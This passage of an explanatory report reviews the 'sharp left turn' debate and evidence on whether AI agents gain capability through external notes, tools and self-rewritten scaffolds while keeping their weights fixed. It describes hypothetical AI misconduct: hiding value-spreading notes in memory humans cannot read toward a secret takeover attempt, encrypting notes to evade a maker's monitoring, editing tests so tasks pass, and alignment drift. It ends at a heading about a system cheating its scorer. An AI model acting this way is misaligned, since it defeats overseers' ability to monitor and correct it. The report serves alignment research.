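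In a comment under his post, Byrnes defines the sharp left turn as the transition from no open-ended autonomous learning to open-ended autonomous learning. Soares includes the failure of alignment in his definition, but under Byrnes's definition it is a likely consequence that needs its own argument. Byrnes also separates the transition from two other routes to better AI: larger models, and AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. That progress did not come from early humans breeding more intelligent children, which would correspond to AI systems designing better AI systems. An agent that becomes far more capable with the same weights would resemble the human case more closely than a series of ever larger models does.

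The transition need not be sudden. Byrnes expects it to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but he also expects people to waste that time.

### A change of circumstances that the learner causes

The argument that alignment fails at this point depends on distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it meets later. The cause is usually outside the system, as when the climate cools and an animal's habits no longer suit it. A learner with all three ingredients also changes its own situation, because every discovery gives it new options and new ways of thinking. According to Soares's attractor argument, its capability will survive the change, but nothing comparable preserves its aims.

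Byrnes finds evolution a poor analogy for AI training and replaces it with a story about a designer named Ev. She creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as hunger, a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury. She tests them in the Africa of the time, where the drives produce the behaviour she wants, and then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds people eating ice cream and exploring video game landscapes. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. The drives remain, but humans have since created things that did not exist when she tested them.

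The story has the same structure as the problem with external capability. Ev tested her design under e₀ and came back to find it running under a very different eₜ. Her mistake was already in the design, but nothing in e₀ could have revealed it, because nobody there could choose between having children and playing a video game.

Whether the outcome counts as a failure is debatable. One commenter replies that much has stayed the same, since people still avoid pain and injury in a world with cars. The commenter expects a well-trained AI to do some wild and unexpected things but still follow a rule as heavily reinforced as not killing humans. Byrnes summarizes other critics' view that Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans have not died out and most still want children. He answers that Ev is fictional, so nobody can say which changes she would mind. He concludes from the story that she would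 be surprised, and that AI developers may be too.

AI developers also have an advantage over Ev, because they can watch their systems all the time, whereas she was absent for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that this "really changes the mental image". He agrees that his version of the problem would disappear if AI systems always thought in the same terms as their supervisors and had the same powers, and if the supervisors continually realigned them. But he doubts that people will work this way, because an AI can hardly run a company without continually working out new things in new fields, and supervisors can't predict what those will be. He also thinks that making alignment research ten times more productive would require systems that can already learn on their own.

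### Whether notes and tools can supply the accumulation

Byrnes doubts that language models will make the transition. He does not see how scaling up the training methods of early 2025 could produce all three ingredients, and he expects some change of algorithm or training to come first. His account therefore supports the worry about external capability only if stored notes, tools and code can provide the accumulation he found missing.

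He returned to the question in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). By "real" continual learning, he means installing new ways of understanding the world and continually building on them, not just keeping track of information. He argues that no system of scratchpads could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old world expert without the twenty years of learning in between, and that no amount of context could turn GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into GPT-5. He also asks whether a model could understand, criticize and extend an entirely new science if given a textbook in its context window, with no change to its weights, and answers "absolutely not".

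The post's technical argument concerns models that learn by imitation. Suppose a language model watches another network learn a video game over a million steps, with the other network's weights changing throughout. Developers then freeze the language model's weights and ask it to continue as the other network would. It would have to reproduce the effect of all the weight changes that the other network would go on to make. Earlier research on in-context learning suggests it might manage this for a few steps, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect it over millions. He also cautions against concluding from this that language models can never reach superintelligence.

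A commenter challenged the distinction with the example of a simple agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and can look it up from then on. Byrnes replied that this was definitely not what he meant by real continual learning. The commenter pointed out that by Byrnes's standard, an agent could fill its database with usable knowledge that would fill a thousand textbooks no one has written, and still not count as a learner.

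The commenter has a point about risk, because the danger depends on what the whole system can do. But Byrnes's objection is about more than wording. The mathematicians in the locked building wrote on paper, and their brains also changed in ways that helped them understand what they had written. An agent with fixed weights has to make sense of the thousandth textbook with the same network that read the first, so more material won't help if the network can't follow it.

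His objection is weaker for code. A script works even if the model calling it could not write it again from scratch, so an agent might keep accumulating procedures well after it stopped accumulating understanding. A later section covers the evidence on how far this goes. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* finds some existing attempts to update agents' memories, tools and scaffolds "somewhat effective", but adds that none has made agents as good at doing research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice.

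Developers may also find ways to keep updating the weights during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that such methods may be closer than many people assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes's doubts about scratchpads would not apply to such a system, but it would lose the readability that Christiano and others valued in agents.

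### Lost correction and new misalignment

A commenter on Soares's original post also raises an objection that applies to everything so far. The commenter grants that an AI that learns a great deal between gradient steps could form and carry out a bad objective before anyone could correct it, which explains why methods based on gradient descent would fail. But the commenter says this doesn't explain why what the AI learns between steps should be particularly likely to be misaligned, and asks whether learning outside training introduces any new source of bad objectives at all.

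These are separate claims, and it helps to give them names. Lost correction is the claim that developers will have no training pass in which to fix a problem before it does harm. New misalignment is the claim that material in the external layer will itself cause problems that (w, e₀) did not have. Roughly,

P(harm) = P(a problem arises) × P(nobody corrects it in time, given that it arises)

The loss of correction raises the last factor, and new misalignment raises the one before it. The missing training pass would do little harm if the external layer almost never created or revealed a problem, and new problems would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe if people always corrected them promptly.

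The lost-correction argument requires dangerous gains to arrive faster than developers can retrain the model, and other remedies, such as deleting a note or withdrawing a tool, to fail. In his passage, Soares writes about AI in general and does not consider these remedies. They are the main reason his point applies less strongly to a language agent than to a system that somehow learned the same things inside its network. For lost correction to be decisive, people must overlook the bad material, fail to understand it, or leave it in place because the agent is too useful.

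New misalignment requires some process that makes the content of e worse from the developers' point of view. This need not happen quickly, since it could do harm over several years if nobody recognized what was happening. Soares's picture of a snowball does not include such a process, because a system that gains capability without gaining alignment might keep the alignment it had.

Byrnes's account falls between the two claims and partly answers the reader in the thread. Unchanged weights can still produce bad behaviour when capability in the external layer brings the model into a wider range of situations than the developers observed. This requires only a flaw in w that the original tests could not reveal, not a corrupting influence in the notes. On this account, new knowledge commonly exposes old flaws, but a model whose good behaviour extended to unfamiliar situations would have none to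 expose.

Byrnes is less certain whether autonomous learning would also change what an AI wants. He recounts Soares's argument that open-ended learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its aims. Byrnes doesn't know whether to believe this. He thinks the matter is "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and would want to know how the particular AI worked.

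### How stored experience could change an agent's aims

Since 2025, several writers have proposed specific processes by which memory could cause new misalignment. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) notes that beliefs affect how people apply their values. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring any more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent with a fixed commitment to being helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems are people and save that conclusion to memory. The same commitment would then lead to very different behaviour.

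Herd compares this belief with a useful one about which folder certain reports belong in. An agent acquires both through work and stores them for later, and he thinks it would be difficult to block one kind without losing the other. He expects companies to accept the risk, because a worker who can't remember anything new is of little use in most jobs. An agent that reflects on its beliefs and values might settle into a stable set, and Herd says this could be good or bad for alignment. His evidence from real systems was limited to reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, which he had not examined closely. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he envisioned. He recommended testing the idea in simple text worlds, where an agent need not be very competent for its beliefs to change.

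A selection effect could favour bad values in particular. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that an AI with long-term aims has a reason to pass them on to later instances of itself, while an AI without them has no reason to pass on their absence. In its example, an AI occasionally notices that it dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does little about this, but sometimes it leaves a note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, encouraging later instances to care more. Over time, the concern grows strong enough to motivate a secret attempt to take control.

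A hypothetical example shows how a rare note could become common. Suppose that 20 later sessions read each such note before it drops out of use, and a tenth of them write a similar one. Each note then leads to two more, so a single note leads to about a thousand in the tenth round. If only one session in 25 writes a similar note, each leads to 0.8 on average and the idea dies out. In either case, tests before release could easily miss the first note. If one session in a thousand writes one, a test of 500 sessions has about a 61% chance of containing none, while 100,000 sessions of real use would contain about a hundred. Redwood Research adds that even a large artificial memory bank would not reproduce the long process of selection that shapes a real one.

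The post calls the risk speculative and reports no clear example of it. It also says that developers may be able to use the original system to look for bad notes, because that system is not consistently misaligned. They would lack this advantage against an AI that was scheming from the start.

Checking each change to an agent as it happens would not necessarily keep it aligned. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), Josh Clymer and two colleagues describe an agent whose long-term memory lets it learn new research topics for months and also changes its propensities. Their "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" is that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if people select the modifications using fixed but unreliable measures of alignment. If each of 1,000 changes had a one in a thousand chance of doing lasting damage that the measures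 missed, the chance of at least one such change would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that the chances are independent and that nobody repairs the damage later. Clymer does not think the hypothesis always holds.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also treats new misalignment separately from the loss of last-mover advantage. It lists three ways an agent's goals could change while it is in use. Developers may lose control over how the agent generalizes from what it learns, the agent may revise its objectives as it reasons about them, and goals may spread between instances through shared memory or continued training. The last two closely match the processes that Herd and Redwood Research describe.

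AI companies have been slow to address this possibility in public. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a 2026 post, said that only Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed misalignment that spreads while a model is in use. The post broadly agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

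## The case that a well-trained model carries its alignment into what it builds

In most scaffolds, the model decides what to record in its notes, and in later sessions the same model decides how far to trust what it reads, so eₜ depends partly on w. On a third view, the quality of the model's training therefore matters more than where the capability is located. A model that shares its developers' goals will write notes that serve those goals and be wary of notes that don't, so it hardly matters that no training pass covers the notes.

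### Christiano's reply to Soares

Christiano set out this view in a long 2022 comment on Soares's post criticizing other researchers' plans. One of those plans, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, came from Christiano's own group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano agrees that an AI may gain capability by routes other than gradient descent, but objects that Soares never explains why existing alignment work couldn't handle those routes. ARC's researchers describe a specific way for a capability to extend far beyond training, such as longer chains of valid deduction, or trial and error in a new environment after release, and then ask whether a given alignment method would extend with it.

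He names four possible sources of capability other than gradient descent. He mostly means sources inside the AI, but each has a counterpart in an agent with fixed weights.

An AI might search internally for hypotheses that fit its data or for policies that work well. A scaffold that samples twenty bug fixes and keeps one does the same kind of search where developers can see it. Christiano thinks that aligning such a search is much like aligning gradient descent, which is a search over weights. Developers can't access an internal search directly, so training has to reward the model for aligning it, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He sees no reason why either requirement should be impossible to meet.

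Something like natural selection might also happen inside the AI. Patterns of thought that gain influence would come to dominate its behaviour, although the AI never predicted that they would be useful. Christiano thinks this is harder to handle because the AI has less control over the process. He hopes that the same approach will work, or that the AI can run deliberate searches powerful enough to outdo this accidental selection. In 2022 he gave the problem low priority, partly because it was very remote from existing systems. It is less remote now that agents share memory. The spread of the self-copying notes that worry Redwood Research would be selection of this kind, outside the network.

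The other two places are closer to ordinary thought. An AI might reason about how to think better, as an agent does when it writes itself a procedure, or it might deploy new algorithms that carry their own alignment risks. Christiano's core hope in both cases is that "an aligned model will try to think in an aligned way".

He explains the hope by reversing the evolutionary analogy. If humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have developed a culture that helped increase it, to the extent that they steered their culture on purpose. On this reading, humans departed from genetic fitness because they had never wanted it, and their growing capability only revealed this.

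The hope depends on training having worked, whereas Soares expects it to leave only shallow habits. Christiano's reply doesn't refute this, but it does show that external capability adds little to the worry if the model's good motives are real, and that otherwise the problem started in the weights.

### When a well-meaning model gets it wrong

Christiano concedes that a model may want to stay aligned and still fail. It might adopt a new technique for thinking that brings new alignment problems, just as people who want humanity to flourish may build AI systems that want paperclips.

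He considers this a real problem but not a fatal one. An aligned AI would also see it as a problem and work on it. He would treat such an AI as people treat future generations, who will also face alignment problems that nobody can solve for them in advance. AI will bring new algorithms sooner, but he expects it to bring solutions sooner too. He also knows of no general reason that later algorithms would be much harder to align than present ones.

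The weak step is the assumption that the model will notice a bad lesson. The coding agent described earlier might see the lesson that editing a test makes a task pass as just another useful tip. Even a model with good intentions would save that lesson, and keep it on later readings, unless it understood its owners' wishes well enough to see what was wrong with it.

Still, a well-trained model doesn't have to notice every time. In the earlier hypothetical example, 20 later sessions read each bad note and a tenth of them write a similar one, so each note leads to two more. Now suppose that each session that reads the note also has a one-in-five chance of recognizing the problem and deleting it. The average number of readings falls to

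(1 − 0.8²⁰) / 0.2 ≈ 4.9

and each note leads to about half of another, so the idea dies out. This assumes that every session has an independent chance of noticing, but all the sessions run on the same weights. If w has a blind spot for this kind of note, the thousandth session will miss it just as the first one did, and the number of readings goes back to 20.

Some of Christiano's readers thought he was asking for the wrong kind of argument. One replied that stating a problem concretely can be the hard part, so researchers who work only on problems they can describe will miss the worst ones. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not formal definitions. He said that existing alignment plans fail in more basic ways, and that he knew of none that overcame those difficulties but failed because of a sharp left turn.

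Another reader gave him an example but said it was not particularly probable. A language model with frozen weights runs inside a simple program that gives it goals. It writes hypotheses to a data store, tests them and records the results. It uses these notes to design better prompts for itself and eventually goes "completely off-the-rails" without any further gradient descent. A second frozen model, meant to audit the first, can no longer keep up. The reader compares the system to an immortal scientist with a poor memory, locked in an escape room, who encrypts the notes in case the room's maker is spying.

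This complicates Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Christiano usually thinks about the reporting system one gradient step at a time, asking how to keep a good reporter good after each step. An agent that learns through its notes takes no gradient steps, so the reporter would also have to follow changes in e. But the scientist is determined from the start to escape, so the example shows how external memory could strengthen a misaligned system and doesn't settle whether it could corrupt an aligned one.

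### Pope's account of the human case

Soares's main evidence that alignment gets left behind is human evolution. In a 2023 essay that won first prize in the Open Philanthropy Worldviews contest, Quintin Pope tries to rebut this evidence by explaining why human capability grew so suddenly.

Pope compares two speeds of learning. An animal learns throughout its life, but on his account its death wipes out what it has learned, and natural selection then changes the species only slightly. Humans pass part of their learning on through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, over a generation of 20 years it makes

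2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 × 10⁹

updates, or about 1.2 billion in Pope's rounding. If only 1/10,000 of what each generation learns survives in culture, that still leaves some 120,000 updates for every single step of natural selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts one update in a brain as equal to one step of natural selection, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. But the conclusion would hold despite large errors. If only one part in a hundred million survived, culture would still be ahead by a factor of twelve.

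On this account, human brains had been learning fast all along, but what they learned was lost until culture began to preserve it, so the human turn did not require a sudden improvement in brains. Pope sees no comparable loss in AI development, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the resulting weights.

But a language model without memory does resemble Pope's animals, and a notes file then serves the same function as culture. One reader raised a similar case, noting that people could improve Auto-GPT in many ways without training the model inside it. Pope replied that he had exactly such systems in mind. He said evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn from them, because the human turn depended on a sudden, roughly billionfold increase in optimization, meaning effort that goes into finding what works.

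Notes would release far less than that, measured by computing power. If a company uses as much computing power to run its agents as it used to train their model, and the notes preserve 1/10,000 of what the agents work out, the notes add a ten-thousandth of what training supplied. Pope also doubts that learning from context alone could produce an explosion in general intelligence, because a model that never updates its weights can only sample from the distribution that training gave it. However, computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a note that records one working trick takes almost no computing power to write.

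### Three conditions for a turn like the human one

Pope argues that an AI developer could repeat the human turn, by the same mechanism, only by doing three things:

1. deliberately creating a very obvious inner optimizer whose objective makes no mention of human values;
2. giving it roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that built it;
3. leaving it to run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

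In the human case, the outer process is natural selection and the inner one is learning within a lifetime. For an agent, the outer process is training and the inner one is accumulating notes and tools. Pope compares meeting all three conditions to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that each condition is stricter than necessary.

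He asks why anyone would have to create the inner optimizer deliberately, or why it would have to be obvious, when all that matters is whether it exists. Whether one exists in an agent that writes its own memory depends on what selects the notes. If the model chooses them, its training in what people want has some influence on every choice. The human case is different because natural selection never gave brains any concept of genetic fitness. If the scaffold simply keeps whatever made the tests pass, the objective omits nearly everything the owners care about, and the first condition holds even though no one intended it.

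On the second condition, Mowshowitz asks why the factor has to be in the billions, when it would be enough for the inner process to be better at the relevant tasks. Agents fall far short in computing power, but they look closer if we count updates. An agent that saves 1,000 notes a day changes e about 180,000 times in the six months before its developers replace w, which is close to Pope's figure for culture. The likeness is superficial because a new model can differ from the old one in billions of numbers, whereas a species barely changes in one generation, so Pope's ratio depends heavily on what counts as a step.

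Agents fit the third condition least well. Natural selection can't intervene when a person is learning the wrong thing, while developers, as Pope points out, can check an AI as often as they like. Mowshowitz replies that a turn can happen even with supervision, if the supervision is too weak. He argues that reproductive fitness still constrains human culture, and did so more effectively when culture changed slowly. Monastic movements, for example, had few children, which limited their size. An agent's owners could likewise fall behind if it rewrites its notes every hour and they read them once a month.

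Agents with fixed weights therefore don't meet the conditions as Pope wrote them. They could meet the looser versions if their owners select notes by score alone and rarely read them.

Another part of Pope's essay fits such agents less well. He denies that humans are an example of one system that behaved well in training and badly after release. Humans today have new brains that learned from new experience, so he regards them as a separate training run. But an agent with fixed weights is one trained system that meets new inputs. Pope's reason for dismissing the human example therefore doesn't apply to the change from (w, e₀) to (w, eₜ), and any reassurance has to come from the training of w.

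### Whether alignment techniques survive new capabilities

Pope does offer some reassurance of that kind. He compares eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, with eleven recent advances in capability. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, even though the researchers behind the advances weren't trying to keep the techniques working. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure.

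One of the eleven advances, RETRO, belongs partly to the external layer because its language model retrieves text from a database. Pope expects that switching to RETRO would disrupt the settings developers had found for human feedback and complicate their analysis by adding another component. He thinks ordinary engineering could deal with both problems. He also urges researchers to test this forecast by pairing techniques with advances at random and measuring the interference.

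His reasoning is less reassuring about memory. He thinks that changing a model's architecture is nearly neutral with respect to its values, but that changing its training data is not. He therefore considers it riskier for AI systems to keep refining their own data, since strange feedback loops could lead them away from human values. An agent's notes are not training data while w stays fixed, but they resemble data much more than architecture, because they are content that the system produces and then acts on.

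Mowshowitz grants that the record so far is some evidence in favor of current alignment techniques, since they could have failed already. But they have only had to work at similar levels of capability, and the people who expect a sharp left turn expect them to fail at higher ones. A test on today's agents can show whether notes corrupt today's models. Extending the result to much more capable agents requires assuming that no sharp left turn happens in between, which is the point in dispute.

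### How much of Pope's argument survives

Mowshowitz also rejects the claim in Pope's title that evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be somewhat worrying. Pope can answer that the history stops being informative once we know its cause and know that AI lacks it. The dispute then depends on how sure anyone can be of the cause. Someone who is 80% confident in Pope's explanation should discount the human example heavily but not ignore it.

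Another critic questioned this explanation, pointing out that animals also pass on what they learn, through teaching and imitation, and that evolution would probably have exploited a large gain from passing on more. Pope replied that animals were already passing on as much as those channels allowed, which gave each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture could pass on more each time. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes his account depend on whether knowledge keeps growing across generations rather than on whether it is passed on at all.

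This brings Pope closer to Byrnes, who objected that passing ideas on is not enough without selection and accumulation. A notes file that only spares an agent from relearning the same facts gives it a fixed head start. If the agent can also discard its errors and build on the rest, the comparison with culture becomes much stronger. Mowshowitz makes the related argument that if human generality came from scaffolding and repeated redesign rather than from better brains, that is a reason to expect AI systems to become more general too. If so, Pope's explanation, which he offered as grounds for calm, makes growth outside the weights look more important.

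Like Pope, Byrnes thinks poorly of the evolution analogy, so he doesn't dispute that part of the essay. He also fairly states the case for expecting alignment to carry over, which he attributes to Pope and to Beren Millidge, another writer on alignment. The argument is that people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. If training can give an AI preferences like this, they will apply to abilities it hasn't yet acquired, and it can ask when a case is unclear.

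One of his readers adds that a language model learns from a far richer specification than the drives humans are born with, because its training data include court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of personal stories. If an agent's weights are fixed, that learning stays whatever goes into the notes.

Byrnes questions whether the resulting motive is robust. An AI working on how proteins fold should use its inventiveness on proteins, not on finding new ways to satisfy whatever drives training gave it. People use theirs for both, which is why Ev found them exploring video games. An agent might likewise keep its wish to be helpful and discover, through its own notes and tools, an easier way to satisfy it that its developers would reject. Christiano would reply that a model that really wanted to help would recognize the substitute and refuse it. Whether it did would depend on what training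 had taught it to count as help. The model and its developers might have had no reason to ask whether the substitute counted until the model built the new tools.

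## How much the external layer adds, and whether its gains accumulate

Notes and tools outside a model's weights matter to the argument only if they make an agent much more capable than its weights alone would. Christiano assumes this when he hopes for readable agents, and so does Soares when he fears gains from outside gradient descent. Soares's fears also depend on the gains continuing, because a sharp left turn requires later improvements that build on earlier ones. If notes and tools gave an agent one large improvement and nothing afterwards, developers could test the improved agent and know what kind of system they had.

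Let S(w, e) be the score of a system with weights w and external layer e on some set of tasks. With the weights fixed, the gain from the external layer is S(w, eₜ) − S(w, e₀). Whether gains accumulate depends on how this difference changes as t grows, so we can't tell from a single comparison, however large the difference is.

### Estimates from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a programming test may be very different achievements, so they converted both into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power C scores p, and the same model scores p* when it uses the technique. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the technique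 would need to reach p*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

CEG = C′ / C

One of their examples is LATS, an agent that explores several possible actions at each step, runs the code it has written and reflects on its failures. GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. By common estimates GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so the CEG is more than 10. However, LATS could use up to 80 times the compute of a single answer at run time, because it could search eight levels deep with five candidates at each level and two model calls per candidate.

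The survey covers techniques that leave the weights unchanged and others that involve some further training. Only the first kind adds capability purely through the external layer.

| Technique | Changes weights? | CEG | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | about 2 to over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | No | under 9 to over 67 | up to 10 times |
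| LATS agent, programming | No | over 10 | about 80 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Yes | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Yes | about 13 | unchanged |
| RETRO (text database) | Yes | almost no gain to 43 | under 1.1 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Yes, for the checker | over 26 | 200 times |

All three tool methods needed fine-tuning, which used at most 3.3% of the original training compute and usually far less. The 2023 figures for tools therefore don't measure the external layer alone, because some of the skill in using an external tool such as a calculator is in the weights. The survey's figure of over 3,900 for InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions comes entirely from training.

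AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is the clearest example of gains from search. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. Developers had fine-tuned both versions, but generating more candidates doesn't change the weights.

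Most of the techniques have a CEG above 5, and many are above 20. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single figure, because they ran no experiments and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their methods look best. A high CEG can also just mean that extra training doesn't help much on a particular benchmark. For LATS on a question-answering test, they had only two data points for the effect of training, which showed a 15-point gain from ten times the compute. LATS beat an earlier agent by 39 points, which gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400, an estimate they call very uncertain. CEG also can't be calculated for many agents, because no amount of training lets a language model without tools browse the web or run code.

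The survey contains less evidence on accumulation. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining two techniques with a CEG of 10 each usually gives much less than 100, but they found too few studies to check. They think some gains may be available only once. For example, taking the most common of many answers is an obvious trick, and there may not be a much better way to choose among them. Prompts and agent designs did keep improving, but researchers made those improvements by building on one another's papers, so people were supplying two of Byrnes's three ingredients, selection and accumulation.

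Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, was a partial exception. It writes code for an action, saves it to a skill library, and builds more complicated actions by calling the simpler ones. It obtained more kinds of items than the agents it was compared with, given the same number of interactions with the game.

### One model in two harnesses

Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so the 2023 figures can't be carried over to current models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model, with the same weights, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers.

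The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model what it needs to play, but the model's earlier thinking carries over only through what it chooses to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that earlier work remains available.

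The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At low effort, it scores 17.5% and 98.0%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

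This is a very large difference for a change that leaves w alone, but it doesn't mean that the adapter supplied the missing ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI says its models learn in training to rely on retained reasoning and on summaries of long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the gap measures what a model loses without the kind of memory it was trained to use, at least as much as what good memory can add.

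The gap between the two harnesses' scores also doesn't measure accumulation over a long period. According to ARC Prize, both harnesses preserve information during play, and neither result measures what a model might carry from one game to the next. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which is partly why ARC Prize says the result isn't proof of artificial general intelligence. Nor does the gap measure progress between models. TNW notes that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, set one model's adapter score beside the other's Standard score.

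ARC Prize saw something closer to accumulation when it ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another for patrolling guards. Each program extended what Astra could already do. It also used a program to find mistakes by checking its predictions against what happened in the game. But Astra made a separate set of tools for each game, so each set apparently stopped growing when its game ended.

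More scaffolding is not always better. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that one winning entry, built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, got its top score from a run with all of its extra scaffolding switched off.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

To find out whether external gains build on one another, researchers have to let a system improve itself repeatedly and see which parts of the process the gains depend on. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues did this with coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name comes from a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries a change and measures the result.

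The DGM starts with one simple agent, a language model with frozen weights and tools for running commands and editing files. At each step the DGM picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The chosen agent examines logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The DGM then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and stays there even if it scores low, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later.

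After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The improvements were ordinary engineering. Agents learned to replace a single passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task, then have a model choose the best.

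Jenny Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts of the process removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the current best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row, where the original agent made all the changes, bears most directly on accumulation. Scores still rose, but the gains tapered off quickly. Letting improved agents make the changes added 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 10 of the 24 on Polyglot, so part of the progress came from earlier improvements making later ones easier to find. The last row shows how much depended on keeping an archive of old versions, since without one a bad modification spoiled everything after it.

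These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the DGM used the same scores to choose its best agent, which favours agents that got lucky. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the gain was 16.5 points instead of 24. The result seems repeatable, since three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The table has only one figure for each reduced version. Jenny Zhang and colleagues say that models have probably seen SWE-bench in training. That would raise the scores of both the first and last agents, which use the same weights, so it doesn't easily explain the improvement.

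The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) paper leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive. The paper describes the system as limited by the model inside it. The DGM also could not change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. In this report's notation, agents could rewrite most of e, but the part of U that decided which versions survived stayed fixed.

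The DGM removes errors only crudely. About half of the new agents (51.3% on SWE-bench) could still edit code, and the DGM discarded the rest. A subtler fault can remain in a line of agents as long as it scores well. The DGM gets past such faults mainly by branching from an older agent rather than by diagnosing them.

Scaffold gains transferred unevenly between models. The best agent from SWE-bench was developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, it scored 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19.0% with the same newer model. The scaffold therefore added 40.5 points for the newer model, compared with 30 for the original. This suggests a form of accumulation that survives a change of weights, since a company could replace w with w′ and find that its old scaffold helped more than before. But the gain with o3-mini was 10 points, and on Polyglot the best scaffold added only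 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jenny Zhang and colleagues interpret the Polyglot figures as evidence that the improvements generalize, but gains this small are weak evidence for that.

Transfer was also uneven between the two benchmarks, both of which test only programming. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

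### How the system cheated its scorer

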